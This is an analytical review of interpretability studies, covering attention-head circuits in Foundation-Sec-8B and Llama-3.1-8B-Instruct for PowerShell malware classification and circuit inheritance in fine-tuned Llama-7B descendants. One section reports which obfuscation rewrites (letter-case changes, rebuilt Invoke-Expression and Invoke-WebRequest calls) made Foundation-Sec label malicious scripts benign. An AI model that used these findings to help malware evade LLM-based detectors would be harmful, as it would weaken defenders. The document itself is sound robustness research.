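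DownloadFile accounts for half of the pairs and two thirds of the total drop. Without it, the average drop would be about 2.4 instead of 3.6, so the reported 77 percent loss comes largely from DownloadFile.

Ranking the families by flip rate nearly reverses their ranking by margin drop. Patching lowers the margin most for DownloadFile, but only a fifth of those labels flip. For Invoke-Expression, the drop is less than a third as large, yet half of the labels flip. This is probably because the model starts out far more confident about the DownloadFile scripts, so even a large drop leaves most of their margins above zero. A high flip rate may only mean that a family's scripts started close to the threshold, so it does not show that the family depends more on the circuit.

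None of the seven -EncodedCommand pairs flipped. This could be chance, since at the overall flip rate of 30 percent, all seven would fail to flip about 8 percent of the time. Seven pairs are too few to show whether the route works differently for this family.

### What the patching establishes

Fetterman presents the patching as a test of sufficiency, but the effects he reports are falls in the malicious margin. We would expect such falls when benign activations are patched into a malicious run, not the other way round. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) classifies patches that break a behaviour as tests of necessity. By this standard, Fetterman's figures show that the model needs the route to keep its malicious margin high, but not that the route could make the model call a benign script malicious.

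Swapping the two classes does little to defend the label. Neither script in a pair is a damaged copy of the other, so we can equally ask whether benign activations on the route are sufficient for a benign verdict. They were sufficient in 87 pairs, but in the other 206 (70 percent) the model still answered "malicious".

The 77 percent loss also overstates how much of the decision the route accounts for. It measures the drop against a margin of zero instead of the benign script's margin, which is below zero in every pair because Fetterman kept only correct classifications. As a hypothetical example, if the benign margins averaged −2, the drop of 3.61 would be 54 percent of the distance between the malicious and benign margins.

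### The same layers in Llama, with a different leading head

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, L0H11 was again the early head that came up most often, in 14 of 18 discovery pairs. Fetterman did not measure the matching count in Foundation-Sec. The strongest late heads were again in layer 12, though L12H28 ranked first in Llama and L12H15 in Foundation-Sec. The route Fetterman traced in Llama centres on L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3.

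Chance would rarely produce this much overlap. Three heads picked at random from layer 12 of Llama would include at least two of Foundation-Sec's four about 3.5 percent of the time, and a random pick from the 32 heads in layer 0 would also have to be L0H11. This calculation takes the two layers as given and assumes that what Fetterman found in Foundation-Sec did not guide his search in Llama. With those caveats, the match is good evidence that the two models share an ancestor whose heads already had at least some tendency towards these roles.

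Fetterman then compared patches of increasing width on 74 pairs:

| Group patched | Flips in Foundation-Sec | Flips in Llama | Drop in Llama's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest route | 24 of 74 | 11 of 74 | 4.87 |
| Stronger route | about 25 of 74 | 18 of 74 | 5.45 |
| Broad group | about 25 of 74 | 36 of 74 | 6.16 |

In Foundation-Sec, the smallest route produces nearly as many flips as the broad group, while in Llama the number of flips more than triples as the group widens. Fetterman infers that Llama uses more heads for this classification and that security training concentrated it in fewer.

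Part of this contrast arises because Llama started with a larger average malicious margin, 8.15 against 3.75 in Foundation-Sec, so a patch has to reduce the margin much more in Llama to flip a label. If the 8.15 applies to the same 74 pairs, the three patches removed about 60, 67 and 76 percent of Llama's margin. By this measure, widening the group still helps, but the gain looks much smaller than it does in the flip counts.

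Fetterman also notes that patching lowers the margin more in Llama (by 5.45) than in Foundation-Sec (by 3.82). The Llama figure comes from the 74 pairs, but the Foundation-Sec figure is identical to the drop for the four-head group on all 293, so the comparison may mix two sets of scripts.

The bottom row of the table is harder to explain by concentration alone. The broad patch flips about half of Llama's labels but only a third of Foundation-Sec's, even though Foundation-Sec has the smaller margins. If nearly all of Foundation-Sec's evidence were concentrated in a few heads, patching those heads should flip most of its labels. A more cautious reading is that a few heads account for most of the effect within the groups Fetterman tested, while other evidence in Foundation-Sec reaches the output by routes outside those groups.

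The models also differ slightly in accuracy. On the 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec classified all 148 scripts correctly, and Llama classified 141 (95.3 percent) correctly. Fetterman attributes the gap to benign scripts, so Llama's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Foundation-Sec's perfect score may be partly due to selection, since he built his main set of pairs from scripts that Foundation-Sec already classified correctly.

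### Whether Foundation-Sec inherited the circuit

The two models Fetterman compared are siblings, although he calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base. Kassianik and colleagues name the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B as the parent of Foundation-Sec-8B, and Weerawardhena and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only for benchmark comparisons in their report.

Foundation AI's model card, *Foundation Sec 8B Instruct*, lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, and NVIDIA's catalogue page, *llama 3 1 8b instruct nemo*, gives the same origin for Meta's chat model.

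The two models differ in three stages of training: Cisco's continued pretraining on security text, Cisco's instruction tuning, and Meta's instruction tuning. Any of these could have changed which heads contribute most. Fetterman attributes the differences to security fine-tuning, which includes at most the first two.

Even Cisco's share of the training was not all about security. Weerawardhena and colleagues decided that instruction tuning should not try to teach new security knowledge, and relied on the earlier pretraining for that. Fetterman himself says in the post for Cisco that Foundation-Sec had no explicit training in classifying PowerShell. The two chat models also differ in ways that have little to do with malware:

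- On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers by how much people would like them, Foundation-Sec scores 35.5 and Llama 24.5.
- On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Foundation-Sec gets 60 percent right and Llama 68 percent.
- On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Foundation-Sec refuses or answers safely 92 percent of the time and Llama 72 percent.

The last difference may matter here because the malicious verdict in Fetterman's task is the word BLOCK, and training that changes a model's willingness to refuse could plausibly affect how readily it produces such a word.

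Fetterman studied neither the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B nor Foundation-Sec-8B, so his study doesn't show which head leads in the pretrained Llama. If it is L12H28, then Cisco's training moved the lead to L12H15, as he proposes. If it is L12H15, Foundation-Sec kept the original arrangement and Meta's instruction tuning changed it, which would reverse his account. Several heads may also contribute equally in the pretrained model, in which case each company's training made a different head lead. Testing Foundation-Sec-8B as well would separate the effect of the security text from that of the instruction tuning.

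The pretrained models need worked examples in the prompt, so researchers could give all four models the same examples. They could then check that the two chat models still use the heads that Fetterman found using a plain instruction as the prompt.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports a limited form of inheritance. L0H11 and some layer 12 heads were probably already suited to something like this task in the pretrained Llama, but we do not know whether they formed a working classifier there, or whether they do the same job in both chat models. The two chat models handle rewritten scripts differently, which bears on the second question.

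All these results come from one author and one pair of models. Fetterman proposes extending the work to other security models, more command families and a more independent set of model pairs.

### Detecting danger by the absence of safe patterns

A classifier can in principle flag an input as suspicious because it finds signs of danger or because it fails to find signs of safety. Fetterman describes his late heads as carrying evidence that a script is malicious. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) argue for the second mechanism in a related task, detecting vulnerable code. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained Google model with 26 layers of 8 heads each, on 472 C or C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They examined only that model, not its descendants, so their study has no bearing on inheritance.

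To rank the heads, they compared attention on vulnerable and safe functions that the model had classified correctly:

> importance = (peak on vulnerable − peak on safe) + 0.5 × (spread on safe − spread on vulnerable)

The peak is the average of a head's largest attention weight, and the spread is the entropy of its attention, which is high when the head attends a little to many tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads recognise safe patterns such as boundary checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when they detect none.

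Their ablations do not fit this well. If the model classifies code as vulnerable whenever it finds no signs of safety, then disabling a head that detects those signs should make it classify more code as vulnerable. They disabled L0H2, one of the five, on functions that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy was still 95 percent on safe code but fell to 62 percent on vulnerable code, so removing the head pushed answers towards "safe". Ablating all of layer 11 had a similar but stronger effect, with accuracy falling to 65 percent on safe functions and 6 percent on vulnerable ones.

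The accuracies also imply that only about 27 percent of the functions in the ablation tests were vulnerable, although the full set was balanced. This would happen if Gemma already answered "safe" to most code and so got few vulnerable functions right before ablation. In that case, it would not default to "vulnerable". The attention scores show where a head attends, but not what it writes to the residual stream. A head could attend strongly to safe code and still supply evidence the model needs to recognise vulnerable code.

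Fetterman's patching has the same ambiguity. When benign activations replace malicious ones in layer 12, the margin may fall because the patch removes evidence of malice or because it adds evidence of harmlessness. Ablation can help separate the two because it adds nothing from the benign script. If the heads mainly signalled harmlessness, removing them should leave the malicious margin intact or raise it. Fetterman uses the loss of malicious margin under ablation to measure how far a script depends on the circuit, and such a loss favours his view that these heads carry evidence of malice.

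## Malicious PowerShell scripts: how fine-tuning changed the use of the evidence

Foundation-Sec and Llama share L0H11 and several important heads in layer 12. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they do, Foundation-Sec labelled 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts benign, while Llama labelled them all malicious.

On ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec had been the slightly more accurate of the two models. Fetterman attributes the misses to fine-tuning, which he says left the detection heads in place but changed how the MLP blocks use the heads' evidence. He also proposes two tools for predicting such misses. The misses are well documented, but there is much less evidence for the explanation and the tools.

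### Nineteen misses among 153 variants

Fetterman started from malicious scripts that the model had labelled correctly, so he could attribute any miss to the rewriting. He accepted a variant only if it passed a parsing or manual check and kept the properties that determine its behaviour, such as web addresses, arguments and the programs it launches. Each variant rewrites a command directly, rebuilds a command or string while the script runs, or changes letter case, which PowerShell ignores in command names.

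| Category | Command | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | Invoke-WebRequest | 4 | 4 |
| Direct rewrite | DownloadString | 6 | 2 |
| Direct rewrite | All others | 34 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 |
| Reconstruction | All others | 42 | 0 |
| Letter case | Invoke-Expression | 8 | 5 |
| Letter case | IEX | 4 | 4 |
| Letter case | All others | 51 | 0 |

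All 19 misses were among 26 of the 153 variants. The overall miss rate of 12 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed, and Fetterman himself treats the misses as local counterexamples. Variants made with the same technique are also much alike, so four misses from one technique are closer to one finding than to four.

The misses come from six techniques, two of which share the row for Invoke-Expression and letter case. If each technique were equally likely to defeat either model, all six would defeat the same model about 3 percent of the time. The difference between the models is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a score of 19 to 0 suggests.

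### Llama's larger margins

Llama's perfect score may partly reflect a general lean towards "malicious". Its average margin on malicious scripts is 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. If a rewrite lowered the margin by 5 in both models, they would be equally sensitive to it, but Llama's average would still be positive, at 3.15, while Foundation-Sec's would fall to −1.25 and it would label the script benign.

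Such a lean would also explain Llama's false alarms. If all seven of its errors on the 74 pairs were on benign scripts, it flagged about 9 percent of the benign scripts. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed*, an earlier test of language models on PowerShell, reports a more extreme result for Llama 3, the previous version. That model caught practically every malicious script (recall 1.00), as would a classifier that called everything malicious, but a fifth of the scripts it flagged were benign (precision 0.80).

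Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how far each variant lowers the margin in each model. They could also adjust the thresholds until both models raise the same number of false alarms on benign scripts, then recount the misses. The counts alone show that Foundation-Sec's labels are easier to flip, but not that its margins depend more on wording.

### A new prompt moved the misses

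Fetterman got the 19 misses with a plain classification prompt. He also tried asking the model to judge a script by its overall purpose rather than by individual constructs. With this prompt, Foundation-Sec caught all four Invoke-WebRequest variants it had missed, but began to miss other variants of Invoke-Expression.

The shift is clearest for changes of letter case. On the 43 such variants that do not involve IEX, misses rose from 5 to 12:

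| Command | Missed with the plain prompt | Missed with the purpose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke-Expression | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DownloadString | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All others | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Llama missed no malicious scripts with either prompt. Fetterman concludes in his post for Cisco that a better prompt can redistribute the failures without removing them. Foundation AI's model card contains a similar general warning that performance varies with how a prompt describes security concepts.

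In the accuracy comparison on the 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec classified all 148 ordinary scripts correctly with the purpose prompt, the same prompt that led it to miss 12 of 43 case variants. A security team that chose its prompt by accuracy on ordinary scripts would have had no warning of these misses.

### Whether the MLP blocks reverse the evidence

On the Invoke-WebRequest variants that Foundation-Sec missed, Fetterman found that the layer 12 heads still added evidence of malice, but the balance of evidence in the residual stream had shifted towards benign by the input to layer 13. He attributes this shift to the MLP blocks.

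Because the residual stream is a sum, the score along the malicious direction at that point splits into three parts:

> score entering layer 13 = embedding + attention in layers 0–12 + MLP blocks in layers 0–12

As a made-up example, if attention adds 2 and the total is −1, the embedding and MLP blocks must together contribute −3. In the purpose-prompt comparison, Llama's score at the same point stayed positive on the same scripts, so the change of sign seems specific to Foundation-Sec.

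Fetterman describes this as a reversal of the signal, but the MLP blocks in layers 0 to 11 run before the layer 12 heads, so they cannot act on what those heads write. They can only supply evidence of their own or change what the heads read. The layer 12 MLP block is the only one that could invert the heads' output before layer 13.

Fetterman finds that the effect is spread over layers 0 to 12 and that no single block explains it. Much of it is therefore probably competing evidence that outweighs the heads. He describes the reconstructed Invoke-Expression variants in the same way, saying that the MLP blocks introduce a competing signal.

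Disabling the layer 12 heads on a missed variant would help distinguish the two accounts. The margin should move towards malicious if a later MLP block inverts the heads' evidence, and further towards benign if other components merely outweigh it.

Patching gives some support to the idea that attention still responds to malicious content. It flipped the labels of all four missed Invoke-Expression reconstructions. Foundation-Sec had called them benign, so the flips must have been towards malicious. But if Fetterman patched in the heads' activations from the original scripts, the result also suggests that the heads carried less evidence on the variants, because the patch would have changed almost nothing if the evidence had been the same in both.

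For letter case, Fetterman infers that the difference between the models must come from how their MLP blocks transform the embeddings, because both models use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and so receive identical tokens. The shared tokenizer rules out a difference in how the text is split, but the embeddings themselves or the attention heads could also differ, because Cisco's training may have changed those too.

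We can be fairly confident that some evidence of malice survives in the missed variants. We don't yet know how the MLP blocks outweigh it, and most of the groups in which Fetterman studied this contain only four variants. A direct test would be to restore the MLP outputs from the original script, leave the heads as they are on the variant, and check whether the malicious label returns.

### The drift probe

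Fetterman's two tools are meant to find vulnerable command families before anyone writes a variant. Both run a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary scripts and look for differences. He uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, although it is Foundation-Sec's sibling rather than its parent.

The first tool is a linear probe on h, the residual-stream vector entering layer 13. Its target is the contribution that one layer 12 head makes along the malicious direction, so it predicts a number instead of a class. Fetterman fits it by ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

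> Σ (contribution − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, a restraint that a probe needs when it has far more weights than scripts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on ordinary malicious scripts, saving h and each head's contribution.
2. Train one probe for each head.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on the same scripts and apply the same probes to its vectors.
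4. Average the predictions for each command family and rank the families by how far the two models differ.

In five-fold cross-validation on the 206 scripts, predicted and measured contributions correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 for the four main heads. Much of this success comes from applying the probe to h just after the layer 12 heads have added their outputs to it. Each contribution is a linear function of one of those outputs, so a linear probe should recover it fairly well. The probe may also benefit from detecting which command a script contains, if the families differ in their average contributions. Correlations within each family would show how much that matters.

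Fetterman then asked whether Llama's vectors could predict how far Foundation-Sec's margin would fall when he ablated the layer 12 heads. The correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17 percent of the variation between scripts. With 293 pairs, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be chance, but it is too weak to pick out individual scripts. Fetterman acknowledges this and recommends comparing family averages. He does not publish a ranking of the seven families by drift, so we cannot check it against the misses.

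Step 3 also assumes that both models represent the same evidence along the same directions. If fine-tuning had only moved the evidence to another direction in Foundation-Sec, the probe would show drift even though the classification still worked. Studies of harmful requests have tested this assumption more directly.

By Fetterman's own account, the heads' evidence survives in the misses, but the MLP blocks outweigh it. This creates another difficulty for a probe trained to estimate the heads' contributions, because it measures the part of the computation that kept working. The probe would detect a change in the MLP blocks only if that change affected the directions it reads.

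### The indicator-token sign test

The second tool measures what the command itself contributes to the verdict. Fetterman takes the tokens that spell the family's command, which he calls indicator tokens, and replaces their embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. The rest of the script stays the same. The change in the margin is

> Δ = margin without the indicator − margin with it

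Δ is negative when the command pushed the verdict towards malicious and positive when it pushed towards benign. The test flags a family if its average Δ is negative in the base model and positive in the fine-tuned one.

Invoke-WebRequest is the only command whose name clearly switched from evidence of malice in Llama to evidence of harmlessness in Foundation-Sec. Removing the command in Llama lowered the margin by an average of 1.60, cutting the odds of a malicious verdict to about a fifth. Removing it in Foundation-Sec raised the margin by an average of 1.13, roughly tripling the odds.

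In Foundation-Sec, the margin rose for 14 of the 19 scripts (73.7 percent). If each script's margin were equally likely to rise or fall, 14 or more would rise about 3 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but the family is small and was one of seven that Fetterman examined.

If the full command name makes Foundation-Sec less likely to label a script malicious, variants without it should be easier to catch, yet the model missed all four. Fetterman proposes that the rewriting removed this benign signal but also disrupted stronger evidence of malice in the surrounding script, and that the second effect was larger. This is possible, but the sign test measures only the first effect. Its flag shows that the command's role differs between the models, but we cannot infer from it which way a variant will move the label.

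The size of Δ is no better as a guide. The largest change in either model was for DownloadFile in Llama, where removing the command lowered the margin by 8.0, yet Llama missed no DownloadFile variants. That drop is nearly as large as Llama's average margin on malicious scripts, and it does not fit well with Fetterman's view that Llama depends less on the exact form of commands.

### How well the tools predicted the misses

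The sign test flagged one family, and Foundation-Sec did fail on that family. Because the test needs only ordinary scripts, a team could have had this warning before writing any variants. The test also takes little compute, just one extra run per script in each model.

But the test did not flag Invoke-Expression or IEX, which account for 13 of the 19 misses. It also did not flag the FromBase64String family, where DownloadString rewrites of scripts account for two more. A team that tested only the flagged family would have found the other 4.

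Four of the seven families contained at least one miss, so flagging a family at random would have been correct 57 percent of the time. One correct flag is therefore weak evidence that the test works. The purpose prompt also removed all four misses in the flagged family while adding misses elsewhere, so the prediction held for only one of the two prompts.

Fetterman presents the output as a ranking of families for further testing, not as a forecast for individual scripts. The sign test can suggest which families to test first, but a team would still have to test the ones it does not flag. No one has yet tried either tool on a second pair of models, and no replication or published reply appears to have come out between June and early October 2026, so we don't know how often the sign test would flag a family that turns out to be safe.

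### General security training or training for the task

Fetterman's preprint presents these results as a warning about small models fine-tuned for a specific task. According to the preprint, the risk arises when a model is trained on data in which certain commands correlate with malice. Foundation-Sec is a poor example of such a model because, as Fetterman acknowledges in a post for Cisco, it was trained for general security knowledge and not for this task.

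Cisco's technical reports are consistent with the post. Kassianik and colleagues gave extra weight to documents about attackers' tactics and procedures when they trained the underlying model, and state that they did not design it for coding tasks. The security benchmarks that Weerawardhena and colleagues used for the chat model consist of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and none requires a verdict on a script. If Cisco's training tied certain command names to a verdict, it may have done so through ordinary prose about attacks. Foundation AI warns that the model may have been trained on known attack patterns and may have difficulty recognising new ones.

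The finding is more troubling in one respect because developers usually test a model on the task they trained it for, and this weakness appeared in a task that the training did not target. We can also infer little from the finding about what happens when developers do train a model on labelled scripts. Such training might tie the verdict even more closely to particular command names, or loosen the tie if the data included rewritten scripts.

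A cleaner test would compare a model trained for one classification task with its direct parent. One possible subject is a version of Foundation-Sec-8B that Kassianik and colleagues fine-tuned to identify attack techniques in threat reports.

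## Entity tracking: one circuit tested in three descendants

Fetterman compared two sibling models without testing their common ancestor. Two years earlier, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used a more informative design in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They found a circuit in a base model and then tested the same heads in three models trained directly from it.

In the entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then names the contents of one box. This is a retrieval task with no classes and no threshold between them, so the results apply to detection circuits only by analogy.

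### Seven boxes and four models

A typical prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", describes five more boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". The box labels are random letters, each object is a single token, and nothing moves between boxes. Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14 percent of the time.

The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first. If both used the same order, the model could find an earlier "Box F contains the" and copy the next word. The prompt is an unfinished sentence, so a base model can complete it without worked examples, and all four models can receive the same text.

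The base model is Llama-7B, from Meta's first generation of Llama models. Its three descendants are:

- Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared
- Goat-7B, fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems with LoRA
- FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues trained on Goat's data without LoRA

Llama answered 66 percent of 500 entity-tracking prompts correctly and Vicuna 67 percent, while Goat and FLoat both reached 82 percent. Arithmetic training had improved a skill it did not target, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the models.

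### Finding the circuit in Llama

They used path patching on 300 prompts, taking the replacement activations from prompts with other objects, labels and questions. For each connection they measured the change in the probability p of the correct object:

> score = (p(patched) − p(original)) / p(original)

If patching a connection lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The researchers started with the heads that affect the output most strongly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back through the model. This produced four groups:

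| Group | Heads | Token where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | The queried label, where it appears in the list | Collect information about that part of the list |
| Position Detectors | 20 | The same label in the question | Work out where in the list the object is |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The last token | Pass that position to the Value Fetchers |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object and copy it |

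Path patching ranks heads but does not say how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues kept 90 and then pruned them. To test a head v, they first disabled a set K of up to 30 percent of the other heads in its group, to allow for backups. With F standing for accuracy, they calculated

> contribution(v) = (F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and v)) / F(circuit without K and v)

They removed heads that contributed less than 1 percent, which left 72. Four heads act at more than one token position and are counted once for each, so the circuit uses 67 different heads out of Llama's 1,024.

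When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit answered 66 percent of prompts correctly, the same as the full model. But they left all the MLP blocks running, so the study provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning changed those blocks, which is where Fetterman locates the change in Foundation-Sec.

The circuit also leaves out some heads that can help with entity tracking. Disabling the seven Position Transmitters cut the circuit's accuracy to 2 percent but the full model's only to 23 percent. The difference could come from backup heads or from heads that the search missed.

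### Testing the same heads in the descendants

To test transfer, Prakash and colleagues applied the list of 72 heads from Llama unchanged to each descendant. Each descendant ran with its own weights and with no activations copied from Llama. The researchers replaced the output of every head not on the list with that head's average output.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
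|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored between 0 and 1 percent, far below the 14 percent expected from guessing among the boxes. These circuits therefore mostly failed to output any object from the list. Random heads drawn from the same layers as the real circuit would have been a stricter baseline.

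The 72 inherited heads reached 73 percent accuracy in Goat, compared with 66 percent in Llama, so the lower faithfulness of the arithmetic models does not mean that the heads got worse. The heads can account for up to 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat gained, but Goat's MLP blocks were also running and may have contributed some of those 7 points.

The exact faithfulness figures depend on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for the GPT-2 name circuit were lower when researchers replaced outputs with outputs from other inputs rather than with averages. The four models can still be compared because their figures all come from the same method.

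The test also lets the 72 heads exchange information by any route, so it shows that the same heads matter but does not establish that the same connections matter. In arithmetic tasks, fine-tuning changes the connections between components more than the components themselves.

### Whether arithmetic training added heads

Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch. The circuit they found in each model had 175 heads and reproduced nearly all of that model's accuracy. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the existing circuit, so the new circuits are roughly supersets of it.

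Part of the difference in circuit size comes from the search. The researchers began with 200 heads in each arithmetic model but only 90 in Llama, so pruning could not have left Llama with a circuit of 175 heads.

Many of the extra heads may also have been useful before the arithmetic training. When the researchers ran Goat's 175-head circuit in Llama, it answered 77 percent of prompts correctly, compared with 66 percent for both the smaller circuit and the full model. FLoat's circuit reached 69 percent in Llama.

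A circuit can outperform the full model only if some of the heads it leaves out hurt performance. The researchers suspect that Llama has heads that make the correct object less likely, like the negative heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Averaging out everything outside Goat's circuit raises Llama's score by 11 points but lowers Goat's by one. Arithmetic training may therefore have helped partly by weakening heads that interfered, but the study did not test this.

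"Superset" is also only loosely accurate. Only 54 of Llama's 72 heads appear in the same group in Goat's circuit, and the same number do in FLoat's. Most of the missing heads are Value Fetchers. Five of these are among Goat's Position Transmitters instead, and one of the five, L15H13, is also a Position Transmitter in FLoat. These heads may have changed roles, or they may have played both roles all along.

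### Testing what the heads do

Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking to find out whether the heads do the same job in each model. This method patches the heads with activations from a second prompt. The researchers choose this prompt so that the model's new answer shows what kind of information the heads carry.

For example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and then asks about Box X. The second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The researchers vary the question in the second prompt:

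| Information being tested | Second prompt asks about | New answer if the heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Box B | Cup, taken from the second prompt |
| The box label | Box Y | Pot, the object in Box Y of the original |
| The object's position | Box C | Cross, the third object in the original |

Trying every combination of heads would take too long. The researchers instead trained a mask with one value W for each head, using 1,000 examples and the loss

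> loss = −logit(target answer) + 0.01 × Σ (1 − W)

Each head keeps its own output when W = 1 and takes the patched output when W = 0. The second term penalises each patched head, so training favours a small set of heads that together produce the target answer.

In Llama, the mask selected all 40 Value Fetchers in the test for the object. In the test for the object's position, it selected 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors. The Structure Readers had little effect on any of the three tests, and their name describes only where they attend.

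The researchers then patched the selected heads in the three descendants and found that each group carried the same kind of information as in Llama. The Value Fetchers had become better at retrieving the object, with a 20 percent improvement in Goat. This evidence comes much closer than anything in the PowerShell study to showing inheritance in the strictest sense, where the components do the same job.

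The evidence is weaker for the heads that appear only in the larger circuits. The researchers say that these heads do exactly the same job. But the masks selected only 89 of the 175 heads in Goat's own circuit, compared with 59 of 72 in Llama's, and we don't know what the unselected heads do.

"Position" is also an incomplete description of what the selected heads carry. Further patching tests suggest that the heads count box-and-object pairs instead of tokens, since adding a pair at the start of the list disrupted them more than adding other text did. But even in the most successful of these tests, the patch produced the predicted object only 38 percent of the time. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that models also retrieve such objects by finding the group that contains the queried item or by following a pointer directly to the answer. Fine-tuning could change the balance between these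 mechanisms without changing which heads carry position.

### Locating the improvement

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out where the improvement came from. They ran both models on the same prompt, took the outputs of one group of heads in Goat, and inserted them into the corresponding heads in Llama. They repeated this for the other groups, and for FLoat.

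Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy from 66 percent to 82 percent, matching the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitters also helped substantially, but less. In both descendants, fine-tuning had evidently kept this information in directions that Llama's later layers could use. Fetterman's drift probe depends on the same kind of compatibility between Llama and Foundation-Sec.

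The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence of where training changed the model. These heads come last in the circuit, and their output already contains the object the fine-tuned model retrieved, so any improvement in Goat's earlier heads, MLP blocks or embeddings would reach Llama through this patch. The Position Transmitter result is more specific because Llama still has to fetch the object with its own heads. It suggests that part of the improvement comes from a better position signal.

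Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Weight Patching* by copying a component's weights instead of its activations. The base model then computes the component's inputs itself, so any gain must come from the copied weights. In a study of instruction following, they traced the likely source of the change to components in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the resulting signal. Copying the weights of Goat's Value Fetchers into Llama would show whether those heads improved or only received better inputs.

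Two other studies give reasons for caution about patching between models:

- *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched the part of a fine-tuned model's activations that its researchers could describe geometrically, and the base model's accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Patching a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0 percent. The part of a representation that researchers understand may not be the part that improved.
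- *Represented but misread* (2026) found that inserting a fine-tuned model's states into its base could shift the result by more than the entire difference between the two models. A hybrid can behave in ways that neither model does.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied inheritance in much smaller models, where they controlled what the model learned before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning often left an existing capability f in place and added a small transformation g on top, which they call a wrapper, so the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

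In the researchers' main example, a model first learns to count letters, with far more practice on "a" than on "b". They then fine-tune it to count "b" on strings where "b" occurs exactly once more than "a". The model can get every answer right by counting "a" as before and adding 1. The "add 1" step is the wrapper, and it fails on strings that don't follow this pattern.

Jain and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways:

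- They removed the neurons that most interfered with the old task. Removing just 5 to 15 restored the model's ability to count "a" and damaged its performance on the new task.
- They trained linear probes on the fine-tuned model and could usually still read the count of "a" from its activations.
- They trained the model on the old task again. It recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if it had practised "b" enough in pretraining, and after about 3,000 steps if it had not. A comparison model that had originally learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn "a", and a higher learning rate.

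Fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, instead of a hundredth, preserved less of the old capability in models that had seen little of "b" in pretraining. Probes recovered less of the old count from these models.

The researchers also trained models to write short stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuning method that cut twists to 12 percent of stories, because a control model with no twists in its pretraining also started at 12 percent. After 300 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 69 or 81 percent of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the learning rate, but in only 44 percent of the control's. Under the other methods, 31 to 69 percent of stories still had twists before retraining, so those models' quick recovery is weaker evidence that a hidden capability survived.

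Prakash et al. and Jain et al. each present the other's study as support, but the two studies describe different changes. Jain et al. describe a wrapper that redirects an old capability towards a new output, while Prakash et al. found that arithmetic training made an existing capability work better. Jain et al.'s synthetic experiments match the arithmetic result more closely when pretraining had already taught the skill that fine-tuning required. In that case, they found that the model mainly amplified its use of the skill.

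The wrapper account can be tested in Foundation-Sec. If a thin wrapper causes the model to miss PowerShell variants, removing a few neurons or briefly retraining on rewritten scripts should restore the malicious label. Fetterman found the effect spread over 13 layers, so a wrapper of only a few neurons is unlikely.

### Applying the results to current models

The synthetic experiments are useful because the researchers knew which capability existed before fine-tuning and could check whether it survived. They do not show how often the same thing happens in a large model with thousands of overlapping skills, and they cover only fine-tuning on a smaller dataset at a low learning rate. Long reinforcement learning, or continued pretraining on billions of tokens as in Foundation-Sec-8B, could change a model more deeply.

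Prakash and colleagues studied real language models, but only one task, one base model of 7 billion parameters and three descendants. They also chose a task that Llama could already do fairly well. A study that starts from a working circuit in the base model can show that the circuit persists, but not how models acquire abilities that the base lacks.

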